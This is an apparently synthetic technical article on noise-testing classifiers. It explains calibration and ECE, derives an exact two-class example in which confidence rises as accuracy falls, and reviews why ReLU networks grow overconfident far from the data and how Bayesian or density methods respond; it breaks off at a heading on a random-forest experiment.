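# Testing a classifier with increasing feature noise: accuracy, confidence and monitoring without labels

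## What the noise test measures and how it is run

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "will repay" and "will default". The model works from features, which are measured properties of each input, such as income, age or the brightness of a pixel. The correct class of an input is its label. Developers usually train a classifier once, on data gathered up to some date, and then use it for weeks or months while the data keep changing. The bank would therefore like to know whether its model is as accurate this month as it was in testing. Measuring accuracy requires labels, but the bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

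A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, and it is available as soon as the model makes a prediction. Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021), in *MACEst*, a paper from Cardiff University and Oracle on estimating confidence, point out that it may be the only measure of quality available in live use. It therefore matters whether confidence falls when accuracy does.

The noise test is an easy way to check in advance whether a classifier's confidence falls when its accuracy does. The tester takes test data with known labels, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the features, and records accuracy and mean confidence at each amount. If the two fall together, a drop in confidence on live data is a usable warning. If accuracy falls sharply while confidence stays high, a monitor that tracks confidence would miss the problem. Green and colleagues ran the test on a random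 forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) describes a similar framework. It adds increasing amounts of drift to simulated production data and compares the confidence of the winning label with a baseline, to find the smallest amount of drift that the monitor consistently detects.

### Confidence, calibration and drift

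Confidence can stand in for accuracy only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.7. In symbols, P(prediction correct | confidence = c) = c for all c between 0 and 1.

No test set holds enough predictions at exactly 0.7 to check this directly, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), pools neighbouring values. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins, sorts the predictions into them by confidence, and computes

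ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, accₘ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and confₘ is their mean confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions among the classes cat, dog and toad. With five equal bins, the predictions fall into three of them:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
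|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The weighted differences add up to an ECE of about 0.104. The model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE ignores the sign of these differences. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set, keeps the sign. Here it is 0.716 − 0.667 = 0.049, less than half the ECE, because the middle bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. A large gap therefore shows that a model is miscalibrated, but a model with a gap near zero may still be miscalibrated.

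ECE also depends on the bins. For the same nine predictions, using ten bins instead of five raises it to 0.176, or to 0.236 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 is counted in the upper of its two neighbouring bins. Nine predictions are an extreme case, but Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that the original definition of ECE left the binning ambiguous. They tried 32 variants of the measure and found that the ranking of calibration methods was generally inconsistent across them. A useless model can also have a low ECE. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 on data that are 70% cats. Its ECE is zero, but it cannot distinguish cats from anything else. This is a reason to plot accuracy and confidence separately instead of reporting a single calibration score.

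A model's calibration holds for a particular population of data. Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, and it has two basic forms. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the features, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the bank starts to receive more applications from young people, but a young applicant with a given income is as likely to repay as before. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, a recession arrives, and applicants of a given age and income default more often than before. Real drift often mixes the two.

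### The protocol

1. Train the classifier on the training data and freeze it, together with any calibration step applied to its outputs.
2. Standardise each feature: subtract its mean in the training data and divide by its standard deviation there. One unit of noise then means one standard deviation of that feature.
3. Choose a series of noise levels σ, starting at 0.
4. At each level, take a clean copy of the test set and add to every feature of every row an independent draw from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
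5. Run the frozen model on the noisy rows and keep the old labels.
6. Record accuracy and mean confidence.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new random draws and average the results.
8. Plot both averages against σ. These are the accuracy curve and the confidence curve, and the vertical distance between them is the confidence gap.

Two mistakes are easy to make. The first is adding each new round of noise to data that is already noisy. The variances then add up, so two rounds with σ = 1 amount to σ = 1.41, and the noise levels on the horizontal axis are wrong. The second is letting an automatic preprocessing step standardise the test set again after the noise is added, which shrinks the noisy features back to unit spread. At σ = 2 this divides every feature by about 2.24, so the model receives a quite different input from the one intended.

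The spacing of the levels deserves some thought. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, went from σ = 0 to σ = 1 in steps of 0.01. They tracked the error of the predicted probabilities instead of accuracy, and they describe a curve with a flat stretch at low noise, a steep one in the middle, and a final stretch where noise dominates the predictions and more of it makes little difference. A coarse grid can step right over the middle stretch. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints*, used whole-number levels from 0 to 10, with ten draws at each, on a classifier that recognises three quantum processors from 1,468 measured features. For one processor, accuracy was 100% at σ = 1, 72.5% at σ = 2 and about 6% at σ = 3, so nearly the whole fall rests on a single intermediate point. (Their "confidence"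 is a margin between distances that can go below zero, not a probability, so it has no confidence gap in the sense used here.)

The same experiment gives a reason to record accuracy separately for each class. Another of the processors kept an accuracy of 100% even at σ = 10. The formula that Ma and colleagues derive for the effect of noise suggests that noise increases the distance to that processor's reference point more slowly than the distances to the other two. Heavy noise would then push samples from all three processors towards that class, so the 100% accuracy would not be evidence of robustness.

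A small dip in the accuracy curve may be sampling error. Each point is a proportion estimated from n test rows, with a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the accuracy. For 1,000 rows and an accuracy of 80%, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, which gives a rough 95% interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. Comparisons between neighbouring noise levels are usually somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both levels use the same rows. Mean confidence is also steadier than accuracy. With two classes it can only vary between 0.5 and 1, which keeps its standard error below 0.008 for 1,000 rows. New noise draws help only in part, because they average out the randomness in the noise but not in which rows ended up in the test set. One of the three quantum processors had seven test samples, and ten noise draws for each would still cover only those seven samples.

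### Choices that change the curves

Noise can destroy different features depending on whether it is added in raw or standardised units. The documentation of Frouros, a Python library for detecting drift, has an example with five artificial features multiplied by 10, 0.1, 5, 15 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in raw units would drown out the second feature and barely affect the fourth. The example therefore gives the noise on each feature the same standard deviation as the feature itself, which is equivalent to σ = 1 on standardised features. The choice of units matters even for decision trees, whose predictions don't otherwise depend on the units of the features.

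Which features receive the noise matters at least as much. In the Frouros example, only the first three features carry information about the class. Adding noise to two of these three cuts a decision tree's accuracy from 92.8% to 63.5%. Adding noise of the same relative size to the two uninformative features leaves accuracy at 92.8%, a difference of one row in 3,000. The usual protocol adds noise to every feature, which is simple and requires no judgement about their importance, but the resulting curve doesn't show which feature caused the drop in accuracy.

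Levene and Harris varied the share of values that received noise. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, their upper bound on the error reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.46 when noise was added to a quarter of the pixel values, and at σ = 0.15 when it was added to all of them. A reported noise level is therefore incomplete without the share of values affected.

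The same σ moves a row further when there are more features. With independent noise on d features, the expected squared distance a row moves is dσ², so the typical distance is about σ√d. For σ = 2 and d = 50, that is 14.1. Two random clean rows with 50 uncorrelated standardised features are typically about √(2 × 50) = 10 apart, so the typical distance the noise moves a row is greater than the typical distance between two clean rows. Even σ = 0.5 moves a row about 3.5 units with 50 features and about 35 with 5,000.

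Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall faster with more features. A model that relies on a few of them is affected only by the noise in those few, and a model that combines many weak signals can average out much of the noise. The full displacement matters most for methods that measure how far a row lies from known data. In Ma and colleagues' formula, the expected squared distance to a class centre grows by σ² times the trace of the inverse covariance matrix, and this trace equals d when the features are uncorrelated with unit variance.

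Real features are usually correlated, and independent noise breaks the links between them. For example, it can raise a person's height while lowering their weight. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, a study from the risk-management group at the bank Wells Fargo, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) compared independent noise with noise that follows the correlations in the data, using records of credit-card default in Taiwan. Independent noise moved the predictions less for all three models they tried, even though it creates stranger rows. For a boosted-tree model, the average change was 0.456 with independent noise and 0.521 with correlated noise. They explain this by saying that the prediction depends on correlated features jointly, so independent errors in them partly cancel, while correlated noise pushes the whole group the same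 way. The noise in these runs was small, at 5% of each feature's standard deviation, and the ordering might not hold at σ = 2.

Clipping can also affect the test results. Noise can produce a negative age or a pixel brighter than white, and Prakash R and colleagues suggest setting such values back to the minimum or maximum found in the data. This changes little at low noise. But if a standardised feature runs from −3 to 3, noise with σ = 3 pushes about a third of the values that started at 0 outside that range, and clipping sets them to exactly −3 or 3. As σ grows further, more values collect at these limits and the displacement stops growing. The curves then flatten, which a reader could easily mistake for robustness.

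Whole-number features need rounding after noise is added, so a count of late payments, for example, doesn't change until the noise exceeds 0.5 in raw units. Prakash R and colleagues therefore increased the noise for such features.

Gaussian noise isn't meaningful for categorical features. Software typically stores a feature such as marital status as a set of columns, one for each category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). Adding noise might turn these values into 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, which don't represent any marital status. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count a row as invalid unless each of these columns holds 0 or 1 and exactly one holds 1. They wrote these rules for deliberate attacks on a model, but the rules also apply to random noise. They repair invalid rows by setting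 the largest of the noisy values to 1 and the rest to 0. The repaired rows are valid, but instead of shifting the values slightly, the noise now either leaves the category unchanged or switches it completely. For a feature with two categories, noise at σ = 0.2 (in the units of the 0s and 1s) changes the category in about one in 5,000 rows, and noise at σ = 1 changes it in 24% of rows.

Prakash R and colleagues offer two alternatives for categorical features. One is to draw a new category at random, in proportion to how common each category is. The other allows a change only if the two categories have a similar average outcome and the resulting combination occurs in the training data. Levene and Harris leave categorical features unchanged, which is probably the safest default, but then the test doesn't show how the model handles errors in those features. In their heart-disease data, 19 of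 the 28 inputs are categorical, and the error bound had not quite doubled even at σ = 1. In their breast-cancer data, where all 30 inputs are continuous, it doubled at σ = 0.30. The unchanged features don't explain all of this difference, because the heart-disease model also started from an error five times as large, which makes doubling harder.

### How long the old labels stay right

Step 5 of the protocol keeps the old labels, which is uncontroversial at low noise. Prakash R and colleagues test only at low noise for this reason. They argue that a good model should respond when important features change a lot, and that one that doesn't may have failed to learn the relationship. With noise at 2% of a standard deviation, nearly all values of a standardised feature stay within 0.06 of the original. At σ = 2 the range is 6 in either direction, which is wide enough to turn a typical row into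 an extreme one.

With images, a person can check whether the original label still fits after the image is damaged. Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C*, a set of damaged MNIST digits for testing vision models. They started with 31 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and rotation, and kept 15. They set the severity of each kind high enough to hurt the models but low enough that a person would still read the same digit, which they confirmed by inspecting the images. A simple neural network scored 99.2% on the clean digits and 91.2% on the damaged ones. Most of its mistakes were on images that a person reads easily, so the original label was still correct and the error was clearly the model's.

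No such check is possible for a row of 50 standardised numbers, and the meaning of the test depends on what the noise represents. Suppose a patient's recorded blood pressure goes from 120 to 160. If the instrument is faulty, the patient is unchanged and the old label "healthy" still holds. But the recorded features now predict the label less well, so P(y | x) has changed along with P(x), and the test is no longer one of pure covariate shift. If the patient's blood pressure really is 160, P(y | x) can stay the same, but "healthy" may now be wrong, and a model that correctly raises the alarm would be scored as making an error. A tester who wants to keep the old labels at high noise is more or less assuming that the noise is measurement error.

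Under that interpretation, some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. As σ grows, the recorded features carry less information about the class, and in the limit no model can do better than always predicting the most common class, which gives 10% accuracy for ten equally common classes. Even an ideal model would therefore score 10% at the far right of the plot. Its confidence would also fall to 10%, so the worrying result is a confidence curve that levels off well above that.

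## A two-class example calculated exactly, and why ReLU networks behave alike

In the example below, mean confidence rises with each increase in noise while accuracy falls towards 50%. This is worse than a confidence curve that levels off too high. On clean data the classifier is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as any classifier can be, so bad training is not the cause. The example has one feature and two classes, so the curves can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

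### The example

The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The feature x follows N(1, 1) in rows with label +1 and N(−1, 1) in rows with label −1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of +1 at a given x equal the ratio of the two densities:

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x)

The probability of +1 is therefore sigmoid(2x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The number inside the sigmoid, here 2x, is the logit, the model's unnormalised score. The best classifier predicts the sign of x with confidence sigmoid(2|x|). At x = 1, for example, it predicts +1 with confidence 0.881, and 88.1% of clean rows there have that label.

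Now freeze the model and run the noise test. The model receives x′ = x + σε, where ε is a draw from N(0, 1). Independent variances add, so x′ follows N(1, 1 + σ²) in rows with label +1. The model classifies these rows correctly when x′ is positive, and the other class is a mirror image, so

accuracy = Φ(1/√(1 + σ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Mean confidence is the average of sigmoid(2|x′|) over the same distribution. It has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate the integral to any precision.

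| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | True probability of +1 at x′ = 1 | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.859 | 0.099 | 0.731 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.673 | 0.893 | 0.220 | 0.599 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.947 | 0.369 | 0.519 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.973 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 101 |

(σ is in the raw units of x here. Over both classes together x has a standard deviation of √2, so σ = 2 would be a noise level of 1.41 on a standardised feature.)

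Confidence rises because the model assigns higher confidence to inputs farther from zero, and noise mostly increases that distance. For example, if a row with label +1 is at x = 1 and noise shifts it by −3, the model receives x′ = −2 and predicts −1 with confidence 0.982, which is higher than its confidence in the correct answer before the noise. Only inputs within a unit or so of zero get low confidence, and fewer inputs fall in that range as σ grows. For large σ, mean confidence is about 1 − 0.277/√(1 + σ²) and accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.399/√(1 + σ²), so the two curves approach 1 and 0.5 at the same rate.

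An alarm triggered by a drop in mean confidence would never go off as the noise increased. At σ = 10, using mean confidence to estimate accuracy would give 97.3%, but the actual accuracy is 54.0%.

### How noise changes the label probabilities

The model's formula was right for clean data, and it is wrong for noisy data because the relationship between feature and label has changed. Repeating the Bayes calculation with variance 1 + σ² in place of 1 gives

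P(y = +1 | x′) = sigmoid(2x′/(1 + σ²))

At x′ = 1 and σ = 2, the correct probability is sigmoid(0.4) = 0.599, while the frozen model still gives 0.881. Added noise makes a reading of 1 weaker evidence of the class, so the noise test isn't pure covariate shift.

Suppose the feature itself had spread out to the distribution that x′ has at σ = 2, and each label still followed the old rule, sigmoid(2x). Under this pure covariate shift, the model would remain perfectly calibrated, and its accuracy would equal its mean confidence, 0.893. With measurement noise, the model receives the same distribution of feature values, but its accuracy is only 0.673. The unlabelled features therefore can't show whether the rise in confidence is justified, as it would be under covariate shift, or misleading, as it is under measurement noise.

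Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides a model's logits by a constant T fitted on labelled held-out data. In this example, dividing the logit 2x′ by T = 1 + σ² gives exactly the right probability. But the developer doesn't know the noise level σ in advance, and fitting on clean held-out data gives T = 1. A compromise value doesn't help much. T = 5, which is right for σ = 2, would give a mean confidence of about 0.61 on clean data, where accuracy is 0.841, and about 0.87 at σ = 10, where accuracy is 0.540.

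### Lost information and fragility

At σ = 2 the model's accuracy is 17 points lower than on clean data, but no other model could have done better. The correct probability, sigmoid(2x′/(1 + σ²)), is above one half exactly when x′ is positive, so predicting the sign of x′ is the best possible rule at every noise level. A new model trained on unlimited noisy data would also end up at 67.3%. The original model's confidence is wrong, but all the lost accuracy is due to information that the noise removed from the feature.

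Adding a second feature is enough to also make a model fragile. Feature A is the x of the example, and feature B has class means of +0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of A within each class. B is more informative than A, and the best classifier for clean data predicts the sign of A + 20B, with an accuracy of 98.7%. Noise with σ = 1 in raw units hides almost all of the information in B, but the frozen model still multiplies B by 20, and its accuracy falls to 59.8%. A model trained on the noisy data would rely mainly on A and reach 76.9%. Of the 39 points that the frozen model loses, about 22 come from lost information and 17 from fragility. Its mean confidence is 98.7% both before and after the noise is added.

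With real data nobody knows the best possible rule, but retraining gives an estimate of its accuracy. At each noise level, the tester also adds noise to the training rows, trains a new model on them, and measures its accuracy on the noisy test rows. The difference between the retrained model's accuracy and the frozen model's is the part of the loss that a better-adapted model could have avoided. The difference between the clean accuracy and the retrained model's accuracy is an upper estimate of the loss due to lost information, because the retrained model may fall short of the best possible rule.

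*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports figures that allow this comparison for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An ordinary network classified 75.9% of clean test images correctly. With Gaussian noise added at five strengths, its accuracy averaged 40.3%, while a network of the same design trained on noisy images averaged 67.5%. So at least 27 of the 36 points lost were due to fragility, and at most about 8 were due to lost information. This is the opposite of the one-feature example, and it is consistent with people's ability to recognise objects in quite noisy photographs.

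Their results also show how a retrained model can fall short of the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained and tested networks at the same noise level. At σ = 0.15, with pixel values between 0 and 1, accuracy was 99.9% on the training images and 77.5% on the test images. The training accuracy shows that the network could correctly classify images it had been trained on, even with fresh noise. Some of the errors on the test images presumably come from too little training data rather than from information missing in the pixels.

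Retraining is more useful as a measurement than as a fix, because a model retrained on Gaussian noise may handle little else. Ford and colleagues tested the ImageNet models on noisy images that had then been JPEG-compressed, a change that is hard for a person to see. The noise-trained model's lead shrank from 27 points to under 4 (40.3% against 36.6%). On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, a noise-trained network scored 19.4% and an ordinary one 85.7%.

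### Errors under noise and distance to the boundary

How fast accuracy falls depends on how close the rows lie to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. If the boundary is flat and a correctly classified row lies at distance d from it, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error. That component follows N(0, σ²) however many features there are, so the chance of an error is

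μ = Φ(−d/σ)

In the one-feature example, the boundary is at zero, and a row with label +1 at x = 1 has d = 1. At σ = 2, the model misclassifies it with probability Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. For a row that starts on the wrong side of the boundary, the chance of an error is Φ(d/σ), so noise sometimes corrects a mistake. Averaging over all rows gives the accuracy formula above.

Ford and colleagues used the formula in reverse to calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate μ: d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If a linear model makes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its boundary is only 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. This would explain adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed very slightly to make a model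 fail. The model's errors under ordinary noise would be enough for them to exist, without a strangely shaped boundary.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used an attack that changes the image in small steps to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the line that the formula predicts. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found a much closer error, at 0.024, so the formula indicates the scale of the distance but doesn't guarantee it for a single image.

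It can also fail altogether. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, a network trained to resist small attacks on MNIST digits had 78.2% accuracy, while an ordinary network had 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

The same geometry explains the confidence curve. In a linear model, the logit is proportional to the row's distance from the boundary, and noise changes that distance by a random amount proportional to σ. A large σ therefore moves rows far from the boundary, mostly to an arbitrary side, and makes their logits large, so any linear classifier with a sigmoid output will eventually be wrong with high confidence, as in the example.

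### Why ReLU networks become linear far from the data

Many neural networks share this behaviour because they are also linear far from the training data. In such a network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through max(0, t), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input to such a classifier by a growing factor α makes the confidence tend to 1. The proof has five steps.

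1. Each hidden unit is either on (t > 0) or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off, every layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a, with one logit for each class.
2. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.
3. The scaled input αx moves along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot come back to it, so the line changes region only a finite number of times. Beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good.
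4. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. One class, k*, has the steepest slope, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
5. The softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to several classes, gives class k* a confidence of 1/(1 + Σ exp(α(vₗ − vₖ*)·x + aₗ − aₖ*)), where the sum runs over the other classes l. Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the confidence tends to 1.

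Step 4 requires the slopes to differ, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes the rare directions in which two different rows give the same slope. They consider the assumption very weak. It fails in a region where all the units of some layer are off, because the output there is constant, but the theorem fails only for inputs whose line ends in such a region. The proof covers convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, a variant that lets through a fraction of each negative value. It does not depend on how the developer trained the network.

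The same argument applies to the noise test, which scales the noise instead of the input. For a fixed draw ε, the noisy row x + σε moves along a straight line as σ grows and eventually stays in one region. Under the same assumption, mean confidence therefore tends to 1. For large σ, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the noise, which carries no information about the label. With K equally common classes, accuracy therefore tends to 1/K and the confidence gap to 1 − 1/K. The one-feature example is the case K = 2, with a single region that covers the whole line.

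Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the logits by a constant only means that α has to be larger by that factor to reach the same confidence. Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues contrast with ReLU networks, can avoid it. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence is close to 1/K. A random forest's confidence levels off because its trees give constant outputs beyond the range of the training data.

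A limit theorem alone doesn't give the amount of noise a tester would need. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on how models generalise beyond their training data, warns that readers often overstate the scope of such results and notes that this theorem is about ReLU. Many current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU and rescale the values inside the network, so the five steps don't apply to them without changes.

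### How far is far away?

Hein and colleagues measured this for networks trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100. They looked for the smallest α that raised the confidence on images of random noise to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. For the MNIST network, then, making a noise image 1.5 times as bright was typically enough to count as "far away".

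Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with fixed limits, such as the brightness of real images, so they clipped the scaled images to the permitted range of 0 to 1. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%. Scaling and clipping turn soft noise into patterns with many pixels at full brightness, and the networks were about as confident on these as on real pictures.

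Without scaling, the results were less extreme. On smoothed noise images, mean confidence was 0.463 for the MNIST network and 0.825 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.991 and 0.949 on their own test images. Confidence therefore fell on noise, but it stayed well above 0.1, the right value for an input that belongs to none of the ten classes. The MNIST network's mean confidence on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.492, but the supplement to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions* includes one that the network classified as a 2 with 99.6% confidence.

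To remedy this, Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise images and penalised the highest confidence that the network gave to any class on them. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first searches for the most confidently classified image near each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and penalises the confidence there. Without this search, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell to 0.100 on ordinary noise but was still 0.985 on noise that an attacker had adjusted. With ACET, its confidence on the adjusted noise was 0.112.

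| Training data | Test error, ordinary | Test error, ACET | Median α for 99.9% confidence, ordinary | Median α, ACET | Clipped images above 95% confidence, ordinary | Clipped images, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.66% | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.52% | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.44% | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.24% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

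The remedy reduces accuracy only slightly, but its effect far from the data varies. The median α became extremely large for MNIST, rose more than fivefold for CIFAR-10 and less than twofold for SVHN, and did not change for CIFAR-100. The network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still holds for it. Hein and colleagues also found it harder to lower the confidence on new images that were similar in structure to the training images. ACET reduced the SVHN network's mean confidence on photographs of classrooms from 0.722 to 0.148, but left the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs unchanged at 0.764.

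### Networks that become less confident

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) dispute the general view that networks are overconfident. They tested networks on eight image and text datasets, each with one or more shifted versions, and measured the size of a shift by how easily a small model could tell the shifted data from the training data. As the shift grew, the predictions usually moved towards the best constant output a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence would fall towards 10%, as an ideal model's would under heavy noise.

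They trace this to the later layers of the networks. Training inputs produce internal signals that line up with a few directions in the weights. Signals from noisy or rotated images line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the constants that each layer adds come to dominate the output. In the networks they examined, those constants alone gave roughly the class frequencies.

This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs that grow without limit. Kang and colleagues make their claim for inputs with many features, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. A network could become less confident over the whole range of noise that an image can contain and still be fully confident on inputs a million times brighter. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs that an attacker had designed, and say that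 they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold. A network's confidence can therefore rise or fall at moderate noise, and a tester can find out which only by running the test.

Limits on the inputs give weaker protection for other kinds of data. Transaction amounts and laboratory values may have no natural maximum, and time has none. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a patient's future diagnosis from a brain scan and the time of the prediction. It reports that, on synthetic and real data, predictions reach their limiting values at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the patient's known records. A clinic could reach these values without any extreme measurement, by requesting a prediction for a later date.

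### Averaging over uncertain weights

Another reply keeps the network and changes how it turns logits into confidence. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value. A Bayesian treatment gives the weights a probability distribution, which is wide where the training data leave them uncertain, and averages the predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed what this does far from the data when there are two classes and the distribution is Gaussian. To a good approximation, the averaged confidence is sigmoid(|z|), with

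z = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8)v(x))

where f(x) is the usual logit and v(x) is its variance under the uncertain weights. Far out, f grows in proportion to the distance and v in proportion to its square. The numerator and the denominator then grow at the same rate, z approaches a constant, and confidence stays below 1. It is enough to treat only the last layer in this way, which a developer can do after training and without moving the decision boundary.

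In their experiments with pairs of similar classes, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise images by 100. An ordinary network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes had a mean confidence of 98.9% on these images, and temperature scaling lowered this only to 97.6%. The last-layer method lowered it to 50.6%, close to the 50% of a guess, but also lowered confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had used noise images to choose how uncertain the weights should be, so testing on brighter noise images fairly strongly favored the method.

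The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. On noise images multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method gave a mean confidence of 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but 99.9% for MNIST, almost the same as the ordinary network's 100%. Both datasets have ten classes. A method that treats all layers, which needs more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

Even with two classes, the limit can be too high to be useful. Suppose the slope in the one-feature example is uncertain, with mean 2 and standard deviation s. The formula then gives a limiting confidence of sigmoid(3.19/s), which is 0.960 for s = 1 and 0.998 for s = 0.5. More training data shrink s and move the limit back towards 1. With unlimited clean data the slope is exactly 2, no uncertainty remains to average over, and the model has the same rising confidence curve as before. The Bayesian treatment accounts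 for uncertainty about the weights, but here the weights are right for the clean data and the error comes from the change in the data.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removed the high limit by adding a source of variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator of z then grows faster than the numerator, so z tends to 0 and confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes. The added variance is close to zero near the training data, so predictions there hardly change.

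That is also its weakness for moderate drift. They measured the share of foreign images that pass as familiar when the confidence threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Tuning the method on familiar images alone reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning it on noise images as well lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar data slightly worse.

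More recent work often keeps the confidence score and adds a separate measure of how familiar an input is. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to an intervention, estimates how dense the training data are around an input's internal representation, and treats low density as weak evidence. The proof that this works far from the data uses the same fact as Hein and colleagues' proof, that a ReLU network is eventually linear along almost any line. This linearity, which drives confidence to 1, also sends the representation to infinity, so the estimated density and the evidence tend to 0. There is no such guarantee at moderate distances, and Hein and colleagues had already cited reports of density models that gave high scores to images unlike any in their training data.

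In the one-feature example with σ = 2, the model gives label +1 a probability of 0.881 at x′ = 1, but the true probability is 0.599. Neither extra variance nor a density estimate would correct this overconfidence, because x′ = 1 lies in the middle of the clean data for +1 and no measure of distance or density would mark it as unusual.

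## A random forest under increasing noise: the 2021 MACEst experiment

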